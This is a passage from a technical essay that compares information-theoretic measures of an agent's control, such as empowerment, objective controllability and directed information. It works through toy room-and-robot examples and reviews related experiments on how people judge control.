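C* depends even on states the agent can't reach, because it treats every state as a goal. With only two states, on and off, hearing the right request improved the faulty switch's success rate by 40 percentage points. Counting the unreachable starting state as a third goal cuts the gain to 27 points. If the robot's three rooms belonged to a house with 97 more rooms it couldn't reach, the hall's C* would fall from 0.6 to 0.018. The ranking of rooms within the house wouldn't change, because every C* is divided by the same N_s. But comparing C* between a small environment and a large one makes little sense without first multiplying each value by its environment's N_s.

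Starting from goals also doesn't remove the problem of control over things that nobody cares about. If one building contains both the locked hall with ten lamps and the open hall, and each state records the robot's room and the setting of every lamp, then C* is 10/N_s in the locked hall and 1.8/N_s in the open one. This is the same ranking that empowerment gives. If the goals are rooms, regardless of the lamps, the locked hall's score drops to zero. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that practical goals often specify only part of the state, such as a location but not a speed, and leave that extension to later work. Still, choosing what matters may be more natural with a list of goals than with a list of sensors.

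They do relax the third assumption. If some goals are more likely than others, they draw both the true goal and the random one from the actual distribution of goals. The identity then becomes a pair of bounds,

p_min + C ≤ J ≤ p_max + C,

where p_min and p_max are the probabilities of the least likely and the most likely goal. When all goals are equally likely, both are 1/N_s and the identity returns.

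The result is looser because a deaf agent no longer has a fixed score. Suppose the goal is the hall 80% of the time, and the kitchen or the study 10% of the time each. A robot that never leaves the hall succeeds 80% of the time, and one that always goes left succeeds 10% of the time. Both have a C of 0, so an agent can do very well with no control if the most common goal is what would have happened anyway.

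The policy with the most control may then fall short of the best policy, though by no more than p_max − p_min. For example, suppose the robot can also charge at the study door, which gets it into the study with probability 0.75 and otherwise bounces it back into the kitchen. The ordinary method is better for reaching the study, because it works with probability 0.8. But when it fails, the robot is in the hall, which is the most common goal, so pursuing the study often satisfies a request for the hall by accident. This raises the score for pursuing a random goal, which C subtracts, so maximising C favours charging. Charging lowers J only from 0.98 to 0.975, while the bound would allow a loss of 0.7.

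The relationships between the three ways of scoring success over several steps hold for any distribution of goals, because those results concern one goal at a time. But when some goals are more likely than others, consistency becomes a stricter condition in the results that set an upper limit on how much information the agent's future carries about its goal. If the hall is eight times as likely as the study, a robot pursuing the study has to reach the study at least eight times as often as a robot pursuing the hall does. Picking the best existing behaviour for each goal no longer guarantees this.

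## When do the one-step measures disagree?

In the row of three rooms, empowerment and objective controllability both put the hall above the kitchen and the study. In any deterministic environment they have to agree in this way, because both depend only on how many states the agent can reach. If that number is n, empowerment is log₂ n and C* is (n − 1)/N_s. Solving the expression for C* gives n = 1 + N_s C*, and so

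E(s) = log₂(1 + N_s C*(s)),

as Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues prove. For the study, where C* is 1/3, the formula gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Whenever C* rises, empowerment rises too, so the two measures put the states in the same order. Ji, Levine and colleagues call this the "log reachability" reading of empowerment.

The logarithm does change how far apart the states' scores are. Going from one reachable next state to two adds 1 bit of empowerment, while going from 100 to 101 adds 0.014 bits. Both steps add 1/N_s to C*. This matters to an agent that receives the score as a reward at every step and maximizes the total. Suppose one route passes through a state with one reachable next state and then a state with nine, while another passes through two states with four each. The uneven route gives 3.17 bits of empowerment and the even one gives 4, but the uneven route gives a total C* of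 8/N_s and the even one gives 6/N_s. An agent that maximizes total empowerment therefore takes the even route, and one that maximizes total C* takes the uneven route, even though all transitions are deterministic.

### An upper bound for noisy environments

When actions have random results, the agent no longer reaches a definite number of states. The expression 1 + N_s C* still has a meaning, because it equals the sum of the reachabilities, which is the effective number of actions:

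n_eff(s) = Σₛ′ maxₐ p(s′|s,a) = 1 + N_s C*(s).

Randomness can push empowerment below log₂ n_eff but never above it.

To prove this, write r(s′) for the reachability of s′, and let q(s′) = r(s′)/n_eff. The values of q add up to 1, so q is a probability distribution over next states. Then, for any way p(a) of choosing the actions,

I(A;S′|s) ≤ Σₐ p(a) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) log₂ [ p(s′|s,a) / q(s′) ]

= log₂ n_eff + Σₐ p(a) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) log₂ [ p(s′|s,a) / r(s′) ]

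≤ log₂ n_eff.

Mutual information compares each action's results with the average result. The first line compares them with q instead, which adds the relative entropy between the average result and q. Relative entropy measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative, so the total cannot decrease. The second line substitutes r/n_eff for q. The third drops a sum that is zero or negative, since no action leads to s′ with a probability above r(s′). The bound holds for every p(a), including the one that gives the capacity.

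In the hall, which has 2.8 effective actions, the bound is log₂ 2.8 = 1.49 bits and the empowerment is 1.34. For the light switch that works nine times in ten, the bound is log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits and the empowerment is 0.53.

Some noisy environments reach the bound exactly. Suppose a room, W, has two actions. One leads to g1 or g2 with even odds, and the other leads to g3 or g4 with even odds. All four outcomes have a reachability of 0.5, so n_eff is 2 and the bound is 1 bit. The empowerment is also 1 bit, because anyone who sees the outcome knows which action the agent took. Empowerment drops below the bound only when different actions can lead to the same outcome, so that the outcome no longer identifies the action.

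### The same quantity in privacy research

Information theorists call the bound maximal leakage. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) ask how much an eavesdropper could learn by timing the packets when someone types a password into a remote computer. The connection sends each keystroke immediately, so the timing depends partly on which keys the person pressed.

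They take any secret that depends on the input to such a channel and measure the factor by which seeing the output improves an eavesdropper's chance of guessing it. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest such factor over all possible secrets. Although there are infinitely many secrets, they prove that maximal leakage equals log Σ_y max_x p(y|x). If the inputs are actions and the outputs are next states, this is log₂ n_eff. They also prove that leakage is never smaller than capacity.

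The guessing factor has a counterpart in goal-reaching, where being told the goal raises the best attainable success rate from 1/N_s to n_eff/N_s. The logarithm of the ratio between these rates is log₂ n_eff, and their difference is C*. Cryptographers have used such differences too, but Issa and colleagues prefer the ratio for passwords because the chance of guessing a password is tiny to begin with and any difference would look small.

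One explanation for the gap between capacity and leakage is reliability. Capacity concerns messages that a receiver can reconstruct with almost no error, whereas leakage includes any improvement in guessing, however slight. The ratio of leakage to capacity can be arbitrarily large. If the light switch fails 49% of the time, its leakage is 0.029 bits, about a hundred times its capacity of 0.0003 bits.

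An example they take from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith shows why this worries people who protect secrets. One leak exposes the whole of a random 128-bit key one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise. Another always exposes the first 17 bits. An attacker has at least a 1 in 8 chance of guessing the key with the occasional leak, but only a 1 in 2¹¹¹ chance with the steady one. Yet the mutual information between key and leak is 16.2 bits for the occasional leak and 17 bits for the steady one, so anyone who went by mutual information would fix the steady leak, which is the less dangerous of the two.

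### Two rooms in opposite orders

The same thing can happen with control. For example, an environment might have six states: two rooms, X and Y, and four outcomes, g1 to g4. Room X has two reliable actions, one leading to g1 and the other to g2. Room Y has one action for each of the four outcomes. Each action leads to its own outcome with probability 0.6 and otherwise to one of the other three, with equal probability.

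| | reachability of g1, g2, g3, g4 | n_eff | C* | empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| room X | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.17 | 1 bit |
| room Y | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.23 | 0.40 bits |

Objective controllability is higher for Y and empowerment is higher for X, by a wide margin. The upper bound on Y's empowerment is 1.26 bits, but noise reduces the actual value to less than a third of that.

Suppose the agent in Y uses its four actions equally often, which is the best it can do by symmetry. An observer who doesn't know which action it took starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. If the observer then sees g1, the action aimed at g1 has a probability of 0.6, and the other three have 0.133 each. That distribution has an entropy of 1.60 bits, so seeing the outcome removes only 0.40 bits of uncertainty. The success rate, by contrast, depends only on the 0.6.

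Changing the reliability of Y's actions shows how differently the two scores respond:

| chance that an action in Y works | C* | empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |

C* rises linearly as Y's actions work more often. Empowerment starts almost flat because, close to pure chance, it grows with the square of the agent's advantage over chance, so halving that advantage leaves about a quarter of the bits. It is steepest where actions almost always work. There, a 10% failure rate removes nearly a third of Y's bits but only 13% of its C*. As a result, Y matches X on C* when its actions work half the time, but on empowerment only when they work 81% of the time. Between those two rates, the measures rank the rooms in opposite orders.

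Both rankings are valid, but for different uses. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, capacity gets its practical meaning from coding over many uses of the channel. If an agent had to send a long message through its movements, and could return to the same room after every move, each move from X would carry one bit without error. From Y it would need an error-correcting code and at least two and a half moves per bit. But an agent that gets one attempt at one goal can't spread the attempt over several moves. With six equally likely goals, it succeeds 40% of the time from Y and 33% from X.

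The 50,000 random states that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated suggest that such reversals are common outside constructed examples. Their measure of a person's power, in its simplest form, is the logarithm of the summed reachabilities, which equals log₂ n_eff over one step. This measure averaged 1.23 bits, more than twice the average capacity, so capacity in a typical state was far below the bound.

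They also compared rankings within groups of 50 states, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.58 between empowerment (the capacity) and C*, which rises strictly with log₂ n_eff. This means the two measures put a pair of states from the same group in the same order about 79% of the time and in opposite orders about 21% of the time. The sample favored both measures because every outcome was also a goal, so there were no irrelevant outcomes, such as switching on a useless lamp.

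### Certain, possible and distinct

Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz derive three measures of control from different objectives, and the measures don't all rank X and Y the same way. For the highest expected reward, the measure counts distinct actions, and Y scores higher, 2.4 to 2. For the best chance of a guaranteed reward, it counts the states the agent can reach with certainty, and X scores higher, 2 to 0. For the best chance that a reward is possible, it counts the states the agent could reach, and Y scores higher, 4 to 2.

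To cover all three, they propose degree-ℓ empowerment, Emp_ℓ. It starts from the reachability of each state, adjusts it with a parameter ℓ that shifts the emphasis between certainty and possibility, and averages over all states. At ℓ = 1 it is equivalent to the highest expected reward. Above 1 it favours certain reachability and below 1 possible reachability. The simplest formula that fits this description is

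Emp_ℓ(s) = (1/N_s) Σₛ′ [ maxₐ p(s′|s,a) ]^ℓ.

With ℓ = 1 this is J*. As ℓ grows, every reachability below 1 shrinks towards zero, so in the limit only the states that can be reached with certainty count. As ℓ approaches 0, every reachability above zero grows towards 1, and the sum approaches the number of states that can be reached at all. Room X scores 2/6 for every ℓ, and Y scores 4 × 0.6^ℓ/6. The two tie at ℓ ≈ 1.36, so an agent prefers X only if it values certainty fairly strongly.

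The measure of human power that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take from Heitzig and Potham has a similar exponent, ζ. It raises the chance of attaining each goal to the power ζ, then adds the results. Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be above 1 because one of their axioms is that reliable attainment should count for more than uncertain attainment. Their exponent reflects a judgement about what people ought to have, whereas Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz fit ℓ to what people choose.

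### Where the older measures belong

According to Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz, each earlier measure of control captures only one of the three readings. For instance, Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues interpret Klyubin's empowerment as roughly the number of states the agent can surely reach. Maximum outcome entropy, from a 2009 paper by Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan, is the highest entropy of the next state that the agent can achieve through its choice of actions, or max H(S′). It corresponds to possible reachability.

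To compare them, we can add room W from above and a lottery room, L, where every action leads to each of the four outcomes with probability 0.25.

| | surely reachable | effective actions | possibly reachable | empowerment (bits) | maximum outcome entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 2.4 | 4 | 0.40 | 2 |
| W | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| L | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

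In these rooms, maximum outcome entropy is the logarithm of the number of possibly reachable states. The lottery room gets the highest score on both measures, although the agent's actions there have no effect on the outcome. Maier and Seligman would call its outcomes uncontrollable. If control means that outcomes depend on actions, possible reachability can't be a complete definition of it. Degree-ℓ empowerment has the same problem when ℓ is small. By the formula above, the lottery room scores the same as X at ℓ = 0.5 and higher than X when ℓ is below 0.5.

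Room W doesn't fit the description of empowerment as a count of the states an agent can reach with certainty. The agent has a full bit of empowerment there but can't guarantee any single outcome. It can only guarantee that the outcome will be in a pair it chooses, either g1 and g2 or g3 and g4. Empowerment is better described as the logarithm of the number of groups of outcomes the agent can reliably choose between. Even that is loose, since Y has 0.40 bits, which isn't the base-2 logarithm of a whole number.

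W is also room X with an irrelevant coin toss added to each outcome. Suppose X's actions lead to a left room and a right room, and each contains a coin that shows heads or tails at random. Recording the coin turns two outcomes that an action can reach with certainty into four that an action can reach with probability 1/2. Empowerment and n_eff stay the same, but the sum in degree-ℓ empowerment drops from 2 to 1 at ℓ = 2 and rises from 2 to 2.83 at ℓ = 0.5. For any ℓ other than 1, the score therefore depends on how much irrelevant chance the state description includes.

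The remaining candidate is transfer entropy, which Romain Ligneul proposed in 2021 as a definition of how controllable a task is. Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022), in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, write it as

H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,A),

which is the mutual information between action and next state, given the current state, for the behaviour the agent actually shows. It therefore has the problem of habits. In a simulation of a controllable task, Ligneul and colleagues found that an agent that never explored settled in one preferred state and repeated itself, so both entropies were zero and so was the difference. Taking the maximum over all behaviour removes the problem and, as Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz point out, gives Klyubin's empowerment. So transfer entropy differs from empowerment less in what it counts as control than in what it needs: an observer can estimate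 it from a record of events, provided the agent has tried enough actions.

People may do something like this. Ligneul and colleagues had participants explore a world of three shapes by choosing among three colours. Under some rules the colour decided which shape came next, and under others the previous shape did. The rules were partly random and switched without warning, and there were no rewards. Now and then participants had to predict which shape would follow each of two colours from the same starting shape. Someone who thinks the colours matter should give two different answers.

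The best-fitting model makes two sets of predictions, an "actor" set that uses the action and a "spectator" set that ignores it, and estimates control from the difference between them. In the experiment with 50 people, it correctly predicted whether participants would treat the colours as mattering 72.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for a model with only the actor's predictions. In another experiment with 54 people, participants who had received inescapable electric shocks tended to underestimate their control afterwards and relied more on the spectator's predictions, to a degree that depended on their anxiety.

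That is good evidence that people track how outcomes depend on actions, separately from how predictable the world is. But it can't be evidence for transfer entropy over C*, because both are zero when the colours make no difference and both can be positive when they matter.

### What people choose

Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz designed an experiment in which the three measures disagree. Participants first learned a game set in virtual rooms laid out as three-by-three grids. A gold coin was equally likely to appear in any of the places around the edge, and an action collected the coin if it ended there. Rooms differed in how many actions they offered and in how many possible endpoints each action had. In each of 132 trials, participants then saw two rooms from a set of 12 and said which they would rather be in for collecting gold. They knew that the experimenter would later pick the best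 available action for them.

Degree-ℓ empowerment best explained the choices of 50 of the 71 participants, and predicted more than 80% of those choices. Another 17 fitted a simpler rule of counting the actions and ignoring how reliable they were. The last four fitted only a general model that gives each of the 12 rooms its own free value. About two thirds of the 50 had an ℓ below 1, meaning they favoured possibility, and about a third favoured certainty. Nobody had an ℓ of exactly 1, although simulations showed that the method would have detected this value.

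The full preprint, *An integrative framework for the human sense of control*, reports two experiments, one in which people prepare to seek rewards and one in which they prepare to avoid punishments. The measure predicted preferences in both. This matters because the theory is about readiness in general, and a result from the reward experiment alone might have been specific to collecting coins.

The most surprising result is that no participant had ℓ = 1, the value that collects the most gold. If rooms X and Y were part of this game, with eight places where the coin could appear, Y would yield gold 30% of the time and X 25%. A participant who prefers X is therefore giving up coins for certainty. One with a low ℓ might prefer the lottery room to X, sacrificing coins to feel that anything could happen.

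Such preferences may not be about control. Raising probabilities to a power below 1 makes unlikely wins seem more likely than they are, and people who buy lottery tickets may overestimate their chances in the same way without thinking they control the draw. The experimenter's promise to pick the best action removes differences in skill, so that choices depend on the room. But it also makes this explanation harder to rule out, because the participants don't act themselves.

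The surveys at the end of the experiment offer some evidence that control is involved. They covered people's tolerance of uncertainty and their locus of control, which is how much they think events in their lives depend on them. One component of the answers correlated with log ℓ at 0.45, and people who reported a more internal locus of control tended to have a lower ℓ. But that component accounts for only 11% of the variation in the answers, and Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz say the relationship needs more data.

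People's choices can show which features of a situation they respond to when they prepare for an unknown goal, and how much people differ. This is the right kind of evidence for a definition meant to describe the *sense* of control. Clinicians may need it too, since *Internality and the internalisation of failure* argues that perceived controllability is what ultimately matters for psychiatry, even where it departs from the facts. But a theorem about what an agent can achieve from Y would still be true if most people preferred to wait in X. For an engineer who wants a robot to be ready for a random goal, the choice of ℓ depends on how bad the robot's different failures would be, not on what people prefer.

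A study can test which measure better matches people's sense of control only if it includes the right kind of noise. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) uses data from 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, who start with four elements and combine them into as many as 720 objects. A given combination always has the same result, so one-step empowerment and C* would rank the players' options identically.

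A choice between X and W would be more revealing, because the two rooms have the same empowerment and the same n_eff, and would yield the same amount of gold on average. A person who consistently picks one of them must care about something that neither measure includes. If the participants with a high ℓ all preferred X, that would also show that people who like certainty aren't following Klyubin's empowerment, even though it is sensitive to unreliable actions.

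## How is empowerment defined over several steps?

In the row of three rooms, a robot in the kitchen can get no further than the hall in one step, so its one-step empowerment would be the same if the study didn't exist. Measuring what an agent can bring about later requires looking more than one step ahead, and researchers have defined this in several ways. Most of the definitions agree over a single step, but they give different results when random events occur along the way and the agent can react to them. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues describe the proper multi-step definition as still debated.

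### Fixed sequences of actions

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv replaced the single action with a sequence of K actions and kept everything else:

E_K(s) = max over p(a₀,…,a_K₋₁) of I(A₀,…,A_K₋₁; S_K | S₀ = s).

Open-loop empowerment treats each sequence of K actions as one large action with no inner structure, and takes the state at step K as the outcome. Salge and colleagues point out that this greatly simplifies the problem, and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm works as before. In a deterministic environment, open-loop empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can be in after K steps. In Klyubin's ten-by-ten maze, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 squares) to 5.52 bits (46 squares).

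An agent in a deterministic environment gains nothing by observing its environment as it acts, because it can predict everything it would see. Observations could help if the environment is noisy, but Salge and colleagues guessed in 2013 that using this feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and require far more computation.

Over two steps, the sequence "right, right" gets the robot from the hall into the study with probability 0.96, and watching the door doesn't raise that probability. The hall's two-step empowerment is 1.51 bits whether or not the robot watches the door.

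It is easy to build an environment where looking matters. Here are two, each with five states: a start, two rooms called L and R, and two final states called g1 and g2. The agent always has two actions. From the start, either action leads to L or R with even odds. What happens next depends on the world:

| | action 1 | action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| World 1, from L | g1 | g2 |
| World 1, from R | g2 | g1 |
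| World 2, from L | g1 | g1 |
| World 2, from R | g2 | g2 |

In World 1, an agent that can see which room it is in can choose where it ends up. In World 2, chance determines the agent's final location at the first step, whatever the agent does. A good definition should distinguish between these two worlds.

Open-loop empowerment over two steps is 0 bits in both worlds. That is correct for World 2. In World 1, it is 0 only because the agent commits to its second action before it knows which room it is in, so every action sequence leads to g1 half the time and g2 the other half.

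### Policies that react to what has happened

An obvious repair is to let the agent look. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues keep the same mutual information but take the maximum over policies that can use the whole history of states and actions:

max over π(a_t | history) of I(A₀,…,A_K₋₁; S_K | S₀ = s).

World 1 now scores 1 bit. The agent's first action has no effect on the room, so the agent can use it to record where it will go, with action 1 meaning g1 and action 2 meaning g2. Once it sees the room, it takes whichever action gets it there. Anyone who reads the two actions then knows the final state.

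The trick depends on the agent having two actions at the start. If it had only one, it couldn't leave a note and could achieve at most 0.12 bits, for example by always taking action 1 in L and flipping a coin in R. It could still steer to g1 or g2 at will, so its control would be the same.

World 2 also scores 1 bit, which is a worse problem. Suppose the agent takes action 1 whenever it is in L and action 2 whenever it is in R. Its second action now predicts the final state perfectly, but only because the room determines both. As in the example of umbrellas and rain, mutual information is symmetric and doesn't show what caused what. This didn't matter with a fixed sequence, since nothing the agent encountered along the way could influence its actions. Once the actions depend on the history, they can contain information that the agent had no part in creating.

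The flaw doesn't affect the theorems that Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues prove about this quantity, because those theorems are for deterministic environments, where there is no chance event to copy. But the formula isn't safe to use as a general definition.

### Choosing a skill at the start

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, let the agent react but measure something other than its actions. The agent draws a skill's label z at the start and then follows that skill. The score is the information that the label carries about the final state:

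max over p(z) and π(a | s, z) of I(Z; S_K | S₀ = s).

(They call a skill an "option" and let each one decide when to stop. Fixing the stopping time at K makes the comparison with the other definitions easier.)

The agent draws the label at the start, so the label can't be copied from later events. In World 2 no skill affects the final state, so the value is 0. In World 1 the two skills "go to g1" and "go to g2" always succeed, so the value is 1 bit. It stays at 1 bit even if the start state has only one action, because the agent no longer needs to record information through its choice of action there.

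As with any mutual information, one can write the score in two ways:

I(Z; S_K) = H(S_K) − H(S_K|Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S_K).

The first form is the one used for actions above. According to the second, the agent should have many skills, and an observer who sees only the final state should be able to tell which skill the agent followed. Gregor and colleagues therefore count skills that always lead to the same state as one option, much as Klyubin treated actions with the same effect as one logical action.

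They also show that an agent guided by open-loop empowerment can perform very badly. Their "dangerous" grid world has a narrow corridor that opens onto a large square coloured like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right are safe, and on the other only up and down. Any other move sends the agent to a corner from which it rarely escapes. Safe moves sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was, so an agent carrying out a fixed sequence soon loses track of which colour it is on and ends up stuck in the corner. An agent that can see its cell always has a safe action and can cross the square freely.

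Gregor and colleagues computed the exact open-loop empowerment for sequences of one to six actions. It was low in the square and fell as the sequences got longer, so an agent that maximised it would hide in the corridor. With closed-loop skills, the number of places the agent can reliably reach from the middle of the square grows roughly quadratically with the time available, so the agent should stay there. They argue that this situation is ordinary, since a person who crossed a city by a sequence of steps fixed in advance would almost certainly be run over. Salge and colleagues' guess may hold for robots with sticky doors, but it fails wherever a wrong action has serious consequences and the right one depends on recent events.

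Gregor and colleagues trained agents in a noisy 25-by-25 grid divided into four rooms. The open-loop agent learned to reach the equivalent of 4.7 distinguishable states, and the closed-loop agent 45.9. The exact figures need some caution. The algorithm that produced them treats the actions themselves as the options, and Kwon (2020) showed in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* that its learning signal is biased in stochastic environments, so it can settle below the maximum.

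Ji, Levine and colleagues keep the skills but replace the state at step K with the state S₊ at a random stopping time:

E(s) = max over π of I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s), where P(S₊ = s′) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(S_t = s′), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

World 2 still scores 0. In World 1, suppose the agent stays in g1 or g2 once it gets there. With probability γ², the process lasts long enough for the agent to reach one of them. If it stops earlier, the state gives no information about the skill. The value is therefore γ² bits, or 0.81 bits for γ = 0.9.

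This sum starts at t = 0, so the process can stop before the agent has moved. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues instead start counting at the next state, so the first step always happens, as in the earlier example where the robot stopped in the study with probability 8/9. World 1 then scores γ = 0.9 bits.

### Directed information

Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, had already taken a different approach to feedback. Instead of changing what the agent chooses, he changed the measure of information. He used directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990 for channels with feedback. If each action comes just before the state it helps to produce, the directed information from actions to states is

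I(A → S) = Σ I(A₀,…,A_i₋₁; S_i | S₀,…,S_i₋₁), summed over i = 1, …, K,

and empowerment is its maximum over closed-loop policies. Each term is the information that the actions so far give about the next state, beyond what the earlier states already gave.

In World 2, the first term is 0 because the actions don't affect the room. The second is also 0 because the room already reveals the final state, so the copied action adds no information. In World 1, the first term is again 0, but the second can reach 1 bit because the room alone doesn't reveal the final state, while the room and the action together do.

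Directed information is meant to separate two flows that mutual information lumps together. James and Peter Massey proved in 2005 that the total always splits exactly:

mutual information = information from actions to states + information from states to later actions.

For the copying agent in World 2, the total is 1 bit, all flowing from the room to the action. For the agent in World 1 that leaves itself a note, the total is 2 bits. One bit flows forward, from actions to the final state, and the other flows back, because anyone who knows the note can work out from the second action which room the agent was in. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, David Abel and colleagues treat the forward flow as the agent's empowerment and the backward flow as its plasticity, meaning how much its observations shape its actions.

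So directed information gives the right answers for both worlds, but it ignores whether the agent knows which room it is in. If the agent in World 1 is blindfolded and flips a coin for its second action, the directed information is still 1 bit, because the formula treats the room as known. An observer who sees the room can tell exactly what the action did, but the agent would succeed only half the time if asked to go to g1.

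A distinction in Capdepuy's thesis explains this. Information about the state can raise an agent's empowerment by making the effects of its actions easier to tell apart, or by letting it choose actions that suit the situation. The blindfolded agent's one bit of empowerment comes entirely from telling effects apart. The skill-based definition that uses only the final state assigns this agent zero empowerment, because only an agent that can suit its action to the room can make its skill label recoverable from the final state.

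Abel and colleagues state that their version of empowerment reduces to Klyubin's when restricted to open-loop agents. World 1 is a counterexample, where directed information gives 1 bit and Klyubin's formula gives 0. The claim does hold for a single step.

Directed information counts the states the agent passes through as well as the final one. Suppose the study door is reliable and the robot has two steps from the kitchen. It can finish in any of three rooms, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits under either the open-loop or the skill-based definition. But it can take five paths (kitchen then kitchen, kitchen then hall, hall then kitchen, hall then hall, hall then study), so the directed information is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits.

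Both features have the same explanation. If the agent can see the whole state, maximising the directed information is the same as maximising I(Z; S₁,…,S_K), the information a skill's label Z carries about the entire path. Suppose the label fixes in advance what the agent would do after any history, including the outcomes of any random choices. The label and the path so far then determine the next action. Since the label can affect the next state only through that action, the label and the actions carry the same amount of information about the next state at each step, given the path so far.

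Open-loop empowerment can't exceed the skill-based value, because a fixed sequence of actions is one kind of skill. The skill-based value can't exceed the directed information, because the final state is part of the path. The history-dependent formula has no fixed place in this order. It is too high in World 2 and too low in World 1 if the start state has only one action.

| two-step value in bits | World 1 | World 2 |
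|---|---|---|
| open-loop | 0 | 0 |
| history-dependent policies | 1 | 1 |
| skills, final state | 1 | 0 |
| skills, discounted future (Ji, Levine and colleagues) | γ² | 0 |
| directed information | 1 | 0 |

Some skill-learning work deliberately uses the whole trajectory. *The Journey is the Reward* (2019) learns options for whole trajectories and recommends this for partially observed environments, where the final observation alone may reveal little. However, if the trajectory includes the agent's own actions, four skills, one for each sequence of two actions, give 2 bits even in World 2, where the agent controls nothing. This is the same mistake as giving the robot a sensor for its own last action.

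Whether to measure control over the final state or the path depends on what the control is for. The final state matters if a robot is delivering a parcel, but the route matters if it is patrolling. World 2 rules out the history-dependent formula for stochastic environments, and World 1 rules out the open-loop formula wherever the agent can make observations. Neither helps to choose between the skill-based definition and directed information.

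### Potential and effective empowerment

All the definitions so far take a maximum over what the agent might do. Capdepuy therefore called empowerment a potential quantity and distinguished it from the information that actually flows when a particular controller is running. Ji, Levine and colleagues call the two potential and effective empowerment. For a given set of skills π, the effective empowerment is

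E_eff(π, s) = I^π(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s),

with every label equally likely. The potential empowerment is the largest value that any π can give. In the words of Ji, Lin and colleagues, the potential version measures how good a state is and the effective version how good a set of policies is.

World 1 has a potential empowerment of 1 bit over two steps for any agent. If an agent's two skills are "always take action 1" and "always take action 2", its effective empowerment is 0, since each skill leads to g1 and g2 equally often. If its skills are "go to g1" and "go to g2" but it picks the wrong action one time in ten, its effective empowerment is 0.53 bits, the same as for the faulty light switch.

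Ji, Levine and colleagues show that making every label equally likely does not reduce the empowerment the robot can achieve, even when the best mix of actions is uneven, because the labels are points in a continuous space. In the hall, the best mix gives 1.342 bits over one step. The robot can reproduce it by assigning 39.4% of the space to going left, 34.2% to staying and 26.4% to the door, then drawing a point uniformly at random. With only three labels, one for each action, the actions would be equally likely and the robot would get 1.325 bits.

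An agent that maximises potential empowerment behaves quite differently from one that maximises effective empowerment. Ji, Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. From the top, many routes lead down to different places, so potential empowerment is highest there. One policy uses the potential empowerment of each state as its reward and maximises the discounted total,

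E[ Σ γᵗ E_pot(S_t) ].

One policy takes the robot to the top of the hill and keeps it there, passing on no information, like the robot that settled in the hall. The other policy is a set of skills trained for effective empowerment, with each label standing for a different way down. Following any of these skills uses the control available at the summit but leaves the robot at the foot of the hill, where it has less control. To gain the summit's control and also use it, the robot has to climb first and then choose a route down.

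Methods that learn skills by maximising mutual information maximise effective empowerment from wherever the agent starts. They therefore don't produce agents that seek out empowered states, though people sometimes say they do. The effective empowerment that the learned skills achieve is still useful for judging the starting state, because it is a lower bound on that state's empowerment.

Gregor and colleagues caution against relying on the potential value alone, because a possible action is of no use to an agent that can't learn how to do it. The agent also shouldn't judge states by its present abilities, since it would then avoid states it hasn't yet learned to use. They suggest that it should head for the states where it expects to have the most control after learning. This expected control lies between the effective and the potential values, and it depends on how well the agent learns.

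For some purposes the effective value is the one that matters. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to increase the influence of a person's actions on the future. Their measure is

E[ Σ γᵗ I(A_t; S₊ | S_t) ],

where A_t is the person's current action and S₊ is the state at a random later time. There is no maximum over the person's behaviour. They want the assistant to help with what this person tends to do, without spending effort on abilities the person never uses. The price is the problem of habits: a state in which the person always takes the same action adds nothing to the total.

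Abel and colleagues take the maximum over a chosen set of agents, so one formula covers the whole range. The result is the potential value if the set contains every possible agent, and what an agent actually achieves if the set contains only that agent. The set might instead contain only the agents that a given robot's body or memory allows. The user can also choose separate windows of actions and observations, for example to measure how much the actions in steps 1 to 5 affect what the agent sees in steps 10 to 20. Ordinary directed information can't do this, because its two sequences must both start at the beginning and have the same length. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) adopts this version after comparing it with Klyubin's and Capdepuy's.

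### How far ahead to look

Every multi-step definition leaves someone to choose a horizon K or a discount factor γ, and the choice can change which state comes out on top. The robot with the sticky door shows this even in three rooms:

| empowerment in bits | kitchen | hall | study |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 1 | 1.34 | 1 |
| K = 2 | 1.34 | 1.51 | 1.58 |
| K = 3 | 1.51 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
| very large K | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

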